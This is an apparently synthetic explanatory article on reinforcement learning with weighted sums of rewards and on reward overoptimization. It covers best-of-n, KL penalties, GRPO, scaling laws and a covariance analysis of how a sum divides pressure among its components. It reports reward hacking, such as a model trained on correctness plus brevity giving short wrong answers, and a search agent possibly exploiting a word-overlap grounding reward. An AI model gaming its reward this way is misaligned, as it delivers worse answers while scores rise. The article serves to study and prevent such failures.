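# Weighted sums of rewards and the overoptimization of each reward

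## What it means to train on a weighted sum of rewards

Developers of large language models usually finish training with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each response a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Most developers want several things from a response, so they compute several rewards, multiply each by a weight and add them up.

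Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained a small open model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct final answer and another for a response shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one example, the task was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the arithmetic in 205 tokens and gave the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it wrote 8 tokens and gave the answer 1. Neither reward was faulty, and the brevity reward correctly scored the response as short.

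Many rewards have faults, and strong training tends to produce responses that exploit them. Adding rewards together might speed up this process, because there are more faults to exploit, or slow it down, because a response that exploits a fault in one reward may not score well on the others.

### Where a reward comes from

Some rewards are simple programs that compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. Helpfulness and tone can't be checked this way, so developers build a reward model, a learned function that scores a response as a stand-in for human judgment.

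The raw material is comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt was a question about who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a current source, and that was the preferred answer. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

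P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters to maximize the probability of the choices people made. These probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. The size of a difference reflects how consistently people chose one response over the other.

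### Optimizing against a reward

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training. The developer draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger n means stronger optimization.

A common measure of how far this changes the model's output is the KL divergence. For each response that the new procedure produces, take the logarithm of how much likelier it has become than under the starting model; the average of these logarithms is the KL divergence, in units called nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the standard formula for best-of-n:

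KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Sixteen samples correspond to a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats, a thousand to about 5.9 and sixty thousand to about 10, so the number of samples needed grows quickly with the divergence. Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the KL divergence, here called the optimization distance d, because KL behaves like a squared distance.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for departures from a reference model, normally the starting model:

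maximize E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(trained model ‖ reference model).

The KL penalty coefficient τ is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence from the reference model, so a smaller τ means stronger optimization. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution to this objective. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/τ), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If one response scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e² (about 7) at τ = 0.5 and e¹⁰ (about 22,000) at τ = 0.1.

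Nobody can carry out that calculation over every possible response, so training algorithms approximate it by sampling. Much of the work on multiple rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a cheaper alternative to the older method PPO. PPO trains a second large model to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response i, which sets how strongly the update favors or discourages it, is

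Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

If two of four responses are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If only one is correct, it gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't change the advantages, because the differences from the mean and the standard deviation grow by the same factor.

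GRPO adds the KL penalty to the training loss as a separate term instead of including it in the reward, and the penalty's coefficient varies widely. The DeepSeekMath team set it to 0.04. For the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later reasoning model from the same company, the coefficient was 0.001. The developers also replaced the reference model with the latest trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not keep the model close to its starting point. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations drop the term.

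### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

All of these methods raise the score, which is useful only while the score tracks what the developer wants. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why it applies here. Early in training, a higher score mostly means a better response. Stronger optimization moves the model toward kinds of response that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends more on superficial features such as length or an authoritative tone. The weakness of programmatic checks, by contrast, is that they are narrow. For example, a check on the final answer gives a correct guess the same reward as a derivation.

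Measuring overoptimization requires two scores. The algorithm optimizes the proxy reward but never receives the gold reward, which represents true quality. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold standard because asking people to judge every response would have cost too much. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels. As optimization went on, the gold reward rose and later fell.

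### Adding the rewards up

With several rewards there are several things to maximize, and in general no single model maximizes all of them. Linear scalarization gets around this by replacing the rewards with their weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K,

with fixed weights. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls it the "dominant practical workaround". Each r in the sum is a component, which may be a reward model or a rule-based check. The weights work as exchange rates. With 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, a point of correctness is worth nine points of brevity, and any trade at a better rate than that raises R.

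DeepSeek added rewards to the sum as it developed its reasoning models. The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. It tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for DeepSeek-R1 the developers added a third reward, the share of words in the intended language. They found that this reward slightly lowered performance, but kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read. A later training stage added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

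Weighted sums are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the weighted sum as easy to reason about and tune. Its parts can also be changed separately. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* shows that in TRL, a popular training library, the developer passes the trainer a list of reward functions, and so can replace the format check without touching the accuracy check. The sum is a single number, which is the form of reward GRPO and PPO use, so an existing trainer needs no changes. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adds that linear rewards are easier to compute with and interpret, and that nonlinear effects can go inside the components. The 200-token brevity reward, for example, is a sharp threshold inside a linear sum.

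### Two uses of a sum and two ways to fail

A weighted sum of rewards can describe two different situations. In one, the rewards all estimate the same goal. For example, a developer might train five reward models on the same kind of human comparisons and average their scores. Researchers call such a set of models an ensemble. Each model estimates the true quality of a response with some error, and averaging reduces the effect of errors that only one model makes. Errors that all five models make on the same response remain in the average.

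In the other situation, the components measure different qualities, such as correctness, brevity and format. They can rank the same responses differently even when all are perfectly accurate, and the weights then reflect the developer's preferences. The gold reward is also a choice, and could be correctness alone or a combination that gives brevity a little weight.

The rewards in a sum can also fail in different ways. Training can exploit an error in one of them, raising its score without improving the quality it should measure. The DeepSeek developers saw this happen to learned reward models in large-scale training, so they did not use them for reasoning tasks. They did use learned reward models for general requests, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps because they had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

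Training can also leave a valid component low because the others add more to the total reward or are easier to increase. The short wrong answer about 46^925 is an example. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that when one goal is much easier than the rest, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. Aggregation-induced reward hacking occurs when each reward is valid but the way they are combined makes the model do worse on the main goal.

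A single run can involve both neglect of one component and exploitation of another. Verma trained a search agent, a model that looks things up before answering, on a sum of five components: correctness, grounding in the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed ones. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma blames the structure of the sum, which let the agent neglect correctness and still earn the other four components. But the grounding reward compared the words of the answer with those of the retrieved passages, and an answer can reuse words from a passage that doesn't support it, so some of the decline may have come from exploiting that component. Training on the grounding reward alone would help distinguish the two causes.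 If grounding scores rose in that run too while actual grounding got worse, the component itself would be at fault.

### What "faster" means

A component often has a proxy point, a value beyond which raising the component lowers the gold reward. The question is whether training on the sum takes a component past its proxy point faster than training on that component alone. "Faster" can mean at a smaller KL divergence, at a stronger penalty (a larger τ), or after fewer training steps.

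Whether runs are compared at equal KL divergence or at an equal penalty coefficient matters even when a reward model is simply added to an exact copy of itself, with a weight of 1 on each. At equal KL divergence nothing changes, because the doubled reward ranks every response as before. At an equal penalty coefficient τ, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving τ. At τ = 0.5, a one-point lead then multiplies the odds by about 55 instead of 7, and overoptimization sets in at a penalty that would have been safe for one copy. Weights of one half would remove the difference. GRPO would also remove it, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the doubling, and the two runs would then match at every training step.

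When the components differ, comparing models at equal KL divergence gives the most definite answer. Of all the models within a given KL divergence of the starting model, the one produced by perfectly optimizing a single component has the highest expected score on that component, so training on a sum can at most match it. But actual training is not perfect optimization, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The comparison is fair only when both runs use the same algorithm.

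With the same penalty coefficient, how far each reward rises compared with training on it alone depends on the total weight and on whether the rewards tend to rise together. If each reward keeps a weight of 1 and they favor the same responses, each rises further than it would alone. If the weights add up to 1, each reward's own influence on the model is weaker than it would be alone.

A training step does not move the model by a fixed amount, though steps are what developers count, and when the KL coefficient is zero there is no penalty to compare. For example, if a problem is so hard that every response in a group is wrong, it contributes nothing to training on correctness alone, because every advantage is zero. With an added brevity reward, the short wrong answers score above the long wrong ones, so the same step pushes the model toward short wrong answers.

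## How the true quality rises and falls when one reward is optimized

Judging whether a weighted sum speeds up overoptimization requires a comparison with optimizing each reward alone. Because a single reward involves no weights or correlations between errors, only the quality of the reward model and the strength of optimization vary. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of these two factors in 2022, and later work builds on their curves.

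### The experiment with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as their gold standard. OpenAI had built it for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. A smaller language model wrote 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and the response with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues held back a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by PPO without a KL penalty, and recorded the proxy and gold scores. They set the starting model's average gold reward to 0 and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation.

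One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold reward. With 100 samples, it was a sentence about tornadoes, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold reward. With 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, which scored 0.95 and 0.55. Scores on single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold reward is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it scored the pothole sentence higher than the correct answer, "A sponge".

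### Two fitted curves

The rise and fall of the average gold reward R with the optimization distance d followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α controls the initial rise, and β controls the later decline. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fitted well. They chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted well up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

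The same kind of curve appears when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and two related methods, which train the language model directly on human comparisons. In place of the gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary. As d increased, that share rose and then fell. The reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, both fitted it well, so the rise and fall is better established than either formula.

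### Where the peaks lie

At its peak a curve has a slope of zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd², and the slope is α − 2βd. The peak is therefore at

d = α/2β,

where the gold reward is α²/4β. All of the gain is gone at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d, and the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

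d = exp(α/β − 1).

The gold reward there is β times this distance, and it returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out.

As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n:

| Distance d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples n | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* illustrates these amounts with a procedure that accepts only responses from some set. The KL divergence is then the negative logarithm of that set's probability under the starting model. The 4 nats at the peak are equivalent to accepting only a set of responses that the starting model produces 1.8% of the time.

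In this example, overshooting with best-of-n takes many extra samples and is not very harmful. Going from 150 samples to 22,000 loses a quarter of the gain, and few developers would draw the 24 million samples needed to lose all of it. Overshooting is easier with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

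The same α and β in the reinforcement learning formula would put the peak at d = e³, or about 20, which is a KL divergence of about 400 nats. In this formula β multiplies log d instead of d, so the coefficients of the two formulas are not comparable, and the later peak doesn't mean that reinforcement learning is ten times safer. The peak is also very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.5 moves the reinforcement learning peak from 20 to 2.7, but the best-of-n peak only from 2 to 1. A small error in a fitted β can therefore put the predicted peak of a training run far from the real one.

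In these experiments, a KL penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance but did not change the gold reward at each distance, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

The sample counts in the table rest on the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this formula is an upper bound in general. It is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an extreme example where the formula is far from exact, which amounts to a prompt with two equally likely responses. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n samples are that response. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69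 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is more trustworthy for long, open-ended responses, where samples rarely repeat.

### What changes the rise and the fall

Gao and colleagues trace α and β to different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then favors both high quality and high noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a response 2 points above average on the proxy is on average 1 point above average on the gold reward. Such noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy, but never makes it fall.

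They attribute both the fall and β mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where features such as length no longer indicate quality.

Larger reward models had a smaller β under both methods, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. α also changed steadily with size in the best-of-n fits, while a single α fit all sizes in reinforcement learning. More training data helped too, although the coefficients changed less regularly. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

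The size of the language model being trained mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a larger effect in one setting. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, an 8-billion-parameter writer's gold rating peaked at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter writer's at about step 320. The ratings of two smaller writers peaked near the end of runs of about 460 steps. The two results may be compatible, because the larger writers may have moved further from their starting points with each step.

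Larger judges generally produced better writers, as the earlier curves suggest. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set predicted the writer's quality less reliably. Judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered directly, but their writers reached a lower peak score in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge also answered directly, which may have favored judges of the same kind, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. Still, a developer can't safely infer from a component's test accuracy how far training can optimize it before true quality falls.

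### When the gold reward does not fall

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which the true reward rises and then falls, as well as cases in which it rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then rises.

For best-of-n, the outcome depends on the average gold reward of responses at each rank of the proxy score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that more samples never hurt if this average increases all the way to the top rank. If the average falls among the highest-ranked responses, best-of-n chooses from that region more often as n grows. At n = 64, about half of the chosen responses come from the top 1%. Independent, normally distributed errors never cause such a fall, but heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values unusually often, eventually can. *Tail Competition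 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) adds that even normally distributed scores can produce a decline if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough.

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in true quality in 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. They found few, all of them in code generation. But 32 responses correspond to only 2.5 nats, which is less than where quality peaks in the worked example, so some declines may occur beyond the range they tested.

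They also ran tests with 256 answers per mathematics problem. Correctness did not clearly decline with any reward model that received both question and answer. When one of the models received the answer alone, correctness peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The decline disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual conversation format. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused the decline, which fits the view that reward models fail on inputs unlike their training data.

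### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

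They derive this from a simple model. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. Under these assumptions,

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The limit from K holds no matter how good the reward model is. Mroueh similarly proves that if a reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, its average can rise by at most √2 · σ · d. This is why the gain can grow at most in proportion to d.

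The limit from M exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so no strategy can do better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N. Aouad and colleagues also construct a dataset and a proxy that come within a factor of about √2 of the combined limit when M and K are large.

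The experiments testing the rule used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak for each proxy was the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Replacing best-of-n with the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, applied to the same responses, gave similar results. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, the line in √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation.

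The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. The tests favored the square root only with the larger proxies and clean labels. With either form, the returns to data are small. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

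The main implication for developers is that the KL budget should grow as log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, or about ten times as many samples with best-of-n. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The rule is more useful for adjusting a budget than for setting one from scratch, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. With p = 1, 300,000 comparisons would allow 12.6 nats, well above the 8 nats that correspond to 8,192 samples. The fits also concern the height of the peak, while the advice about where to stop comes from the theory. The formula doesn't show how much quality is lost by going further, because its gain levels off once K exceeds log(pM).

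Splitting a labeling budget of 300,000 comparisons equally among five reward models lowers √(log M) for each by only about 7%, so under this rule each would be nearly as good as a single model trained on all the comparisons.

### From one reward to several

Both sets of scaling laws use a gold reward model in place of people, so they don't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that similarities between reward models could make the artificial setting unrepresentative. Aouad and colleagues selected among existing responses instead of training a language model against their proxies.

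A more basic limitation for weighted sums is that every experiment optimized one score from one source. A researcher could fit the same curves to a run that optimizes a sum, but couldn't tell from the peak which component was responsible. In a sum of helpfulness and brevity rewards, the helpfulness reward could pass its proxy point at d = 1.5 while improvements in brevity kept the gold reward rising until d = 2. Detecting this requires recording each component's score separately. A researcher could train on helpfulness alone, note the helpfulness score when the gold reward peaks, and then find the distance at which training on the sum reaches the same helpfulness score.

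## How a weighted sum divides optimization pressure among its rewards

Suppose training on a helpfulness reward alone reaches its proxy point at a KL divergence of 4 nats. If a developer adds a second reward, part of the model's movement goes toward that reward, and the model may need more than 4 nats to get as far on helpfulness. A short calculation gives the new figure when the optimizer solves the KL-penalized objective exactly. The figure depends on the weights, the correlation between the rewards, and whether the two runs have the same KL divergence or the same penalty coefficient. It also depends on the rewards' scales, so the examples use rewards with equal scales.

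### The exact solution for a sum

Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y to some prompt, and let q be any model that might replace it. The exact solution given earlier for a single reward applies to the sum R as well:

p*(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(R/τ) under the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. Writing out the KL divergence between q and p* and rearranging the terms gives

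E_q[R] − τ · KL(q‖p₀) = τ log Z − τ · KL(q‖p*).

The left side is the training objective, and the first term on the right is the same for every q. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when q equals p*, so only p* maximizes the objective. The only condition is that Z is finite, as Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) note in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*. This is always true when the rewards have an upper limit.

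For a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product:

exp(R/τ) = exp(w₁r₁/τ) × exp(w₂r₂/τ) × … × exp(w_K r_K/τ).

Each reward in the sum multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. Suppose the weights are 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, with τ = 0.2. If one response scores a point higher than another on correctness and a point lower on brevity, correctness multiplies its odds against the other by e^4.5 (about 90) and brevity multiplies them by e^−0.5 (about 0.6), for a net factor of about 55. With equal weights, the two factors would cancel and the odds would not change.

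Because the factors multiply, their order doesn't matter. A developer who trains on correctness to the optimum, then uses that model as the reference for training on brevity, ends up with the same model as one who trains on the sum. Likewise, ten rounds of training at a coefficient τ, each with the previous round's model as the reference, have the same effect as one round at τ/10. This is why replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did for R1, weakens the penalty so much.

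Reweighting also cannot give any probability to a response that has zero probability under the starting model, because distance is measured by KL divergence. Moitra and colleagues show that under the Wasserstein distance, the solution instead moves each response to a nearby one with a higher reward, rather than changing the odds between responses.

### The local covariance law

The exact solution always raises the average of R, but it can lower the average of a component reward. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) derives a simple rule for when this happens, which it calls the local covariance law.

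The rule applies to small steps, where 1/τ is small. In that case exp(R/τ) is close to 1 + R/τ, and Z is close to 1 + R̄/τ, where R̄ is the average of R under the starting model. Dividing one by the other gives

p*(y) ≈ p₀(y) · (1 + (R(y) − R̄)/τ).

Responses with an above-average sum become more likely, and the rest become less likely. To find what happens to component m, multiply both sides by r_m(y) and add over all responses. Its average changes by

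Δr_m ≈ Cov(r_m, R)/τ = [w₁Cov(r_m, r₁) + … + w_K Cov(r_m, r_K)]/τ,

with a remaining error of order 1/τ². These are covariances among responses to the same prompt, which Lu and Jiang then average over prompts. Two rewards may both be low on hard prompts and high on easy ones, but that pattern has no effect here, because training can't move probability from one prompt to another.

One term in the brackets is w_m times the variance of r_m, which is never negative. The component falls if the other terms are negative enough to outweigh it. For two components with equal variances and correlation ρ, the first changes in proportion to w₁ + ρw₂. With ρ = −0.5 and weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the first component changes by 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The second changes by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the same units, so the weighted sum rises by 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.52. In general, the weighted sum changes by Var(R)/τ,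 so it can't fall.

The law also covers properties that are not in the sum at all, such as the gold reward or the error of a reward model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact version for any property g and any τ:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(R/τ))/Z.

When τ is large, exp(R/τ) is nearly a straight line in R, and the formula reduces to the local law. When τ is small, exp(R/τ) is negligible except for the highest-scoring responses, so whether a property rises or falls depends on its value in those few responses. A property can therefore rise under weak optimization of a sum and fall under strong optimization of the same sum.

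PPO and GRPO don't take the exact step, partly because they clip their updates. Clipping removes part of the training signal once a token's probability has changed by more than a set amount. Lu and Jiang prove that a component that would improve without clipping still improves with it if the part removed is small enough.

### A prompt with two typical responses

Lu and Jiang illustrate the law with a prompt to which the model gives only two responses. One is good for objective m and the other is bad. If p is the probability of the bad response, one exact step changes its log-odds by a fixed amount:

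new log(p/(1 − p)) = old log(p/(1 − p)) + (R_bad − R_good)/τ.

If the bad response has the higher sum, its log-odds rise by the same amount at every step and p approaches 1. The covariance between r_m and R is p(1 − p)(r_good − r_bad)(R_good − R_bad), where r_good and r_bad are the two responses' scores on r_m. This covariance is negative at every step, as the law implies.

For a concrete case, let the good response be long and correct and the bad one short and wrong, as in the remainder problem that Li and colleagues used. With weights of 0.4 on correctness and 0.6 on brevity, the sums are 0.4 and 0.6. If the starting model gives the short wrong answer 10% of the time and τ = 0.1, three steps have these effects:

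| Steps | Short wrong answers | Average correctness | Average sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 45% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Both rewards are accurate, and the sum rises at every step. If correctness is the main goal, this is aggregation-induced reward hacking. The outcome also depends sharply on the weights. With 0.6 on correctness and 0.4 on brevity, the same three steps would nearly eliminate the wrong answer.

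The local law correctly predicts that correctness will fall in the first step, but it underestimates the fall. It predicts a fall of 0.18, and the actual fall is 0.35, because a step at τ = 0.1 is too large for the local law to be accurate.

Lu and Jiang also point out that the covariance can change sign during training, because the model's responses change. Adding a third response to the example shows how. Suppose the starting model gives a long wrong answer 80% of the time, a correct answer of medium length 15% of the time and a short wrong answer 5% of the time. Their brevity scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. With weights of 0.3 on correctness and 0.7 on brevity, their weighted sums are 0, 0.65 and 0.70.

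At first the correct answer and the short wrong one both gain probability from the long wrong one. The correct answer's probability rises from 15% to about 65% as τ falls to 0.13. By then the long wrong answer has almost no probability left, and further optimization mainly shifts probability from the correct answer to the short wrong one. The correct answer falls to 52% at τ = 0.05 and 20% at τ = 0.02. A plot of correctness against optimization strength would look like ordinary overoptimization, although neither reward has any error.

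In Lu and Jiang's training experiments, the sign of the covariance indicated some declines in a component reward but not others, which supports the idea that the law holds only locally.

### How far each component moves when scores are normal

A formula for large steps needs an assumption about how the scores vary. The simplest is that the K component scores have a joint normal distribution, with covariance matrix Σ, across the starting model's responses to a prompt. The results below are derived from this assumption and from assuming exact optimization, rather than measured.

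Multiplying a normal density by an exponential such as exp(wᵀr/τ) leaves its shape unchanged and moves its center. (Here wᵀr is the weighted sum R, with the weights and the scores written as vectors.) The averages of the components move by

shift = Σw/τ.

Entry j of Σw is the covariance between component j and the sum, so this is the local covariance law again. When the scores are normally distributed, the law is exact at any τ, because the covariances stay constant while the averages change.

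The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix is half the squared distance between their centers. As *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains, the distance is in units scaled by the covariance, so a move costs less in a direction in which samples already vary a lot. For the shift Σw/τ, the KL divergence is

KL = wᵀΣw/2τ².

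This is also the KL divergence between the two language models, because the reweighting depends on a response only through its scores.

To compare runs at equal KL divergence, solve this equation for 1/τ and substitute the result into the shift. Component j then moves by

shift of component j = √(2 · KL) · (Σw)_j / √(wᵀΣw).

The denominator √(wᵀΣw) is the standard deviation of the sum. Dividing both sides by component j's own standard deviation turns the fraction into a correlation. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, as before, gives

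pressure on component j = √2 · d · corr(r_j, R),

where the pressure on a component is how far its average rises, in standard deviations under the starting model. Training on component j alone makes R equal to r_j, so the correlation is 1 and the pressure is √2 · d. For any other sum, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the correlation can't exceed 1. At equal KL divergence, adding other rewards never pushes a component further than training on it alone, whatever the weights and correlations.

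This limit holds for any distribution of scores. The assumption of normal scores is used only to calculate how many more nats the sum requires.

The formula has some experimental support when there is only one reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which the gain from optimizing a true reward grew in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Those experiments don't test how a sum divides the gain among its components.

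If the rewards are jointly normal and the response chosen by best-of-n is z standard deviations above average on the weighted sum R, it is on average z · corr(r_j, R) standard deviations above average on component j. Each component therefore gets a fraction corr(r_j, R) of the gain it would get if best-of-n selected on it alone with the same n. Exact training on the sum gives the same fraction of the gain from training on that component alone at equal KL divergence.

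### Two equal components

Take two components with equal weights, equal variances and correlation ρ. The correlation of each with their sum is

(1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) = √((1 + ρ)/2).

This is the fraction of its solo pressure that each component receives. Since pressure grows with the square root of the KL divergence, reaching a given score takes 2/(1 + ρ) times as many nats. A component that reaches its proxy point at 4 nats alone has risen by √8, or about 2.83 standard deviations. In the sum it gets there later:

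| Correlation ρ | Fraction of solo pressure | KL divergence at the proxy point |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 16 nats |
| 0 | 0.71 | 8 nats |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 5.3 nats |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4 nats |

If the two components are uncorrelated, summing them doubles the KL divergence that the policy can reach before either component passes its proxy point. If they are perfectly correlated, summing them makes no difference because they are the same reward. Negative correlation gives the longest delay, but only because raising one component tends to lower the other, which delays their useful gains just as much.

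Adding components lengthens the delay. If there are K components with equal weights and equal pairwise correlations ρ, the fraction is √((1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K). With five uncorrelated components, each would reach at 20 nats the point it reaches at 4 nats when optimized alone. With five components at ρ = 0.5, each would reach that point at 6.7 nats, and adding more components could not delay it beyond 8 nats.

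Unequal weights delay overoptimization of the component with the larger weight much less than equal weights do. When components are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the KL divergence divides among them in proportion to their squared weights. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the first component accounts for 98.8% of the divergence and reaches its proxy point at 4.05 nats, compared with 4 nats alone. The second would need 328 nats. Adding a reward with a small weight therefore does almost nothing to delay overoptimization of a reward with a large one.

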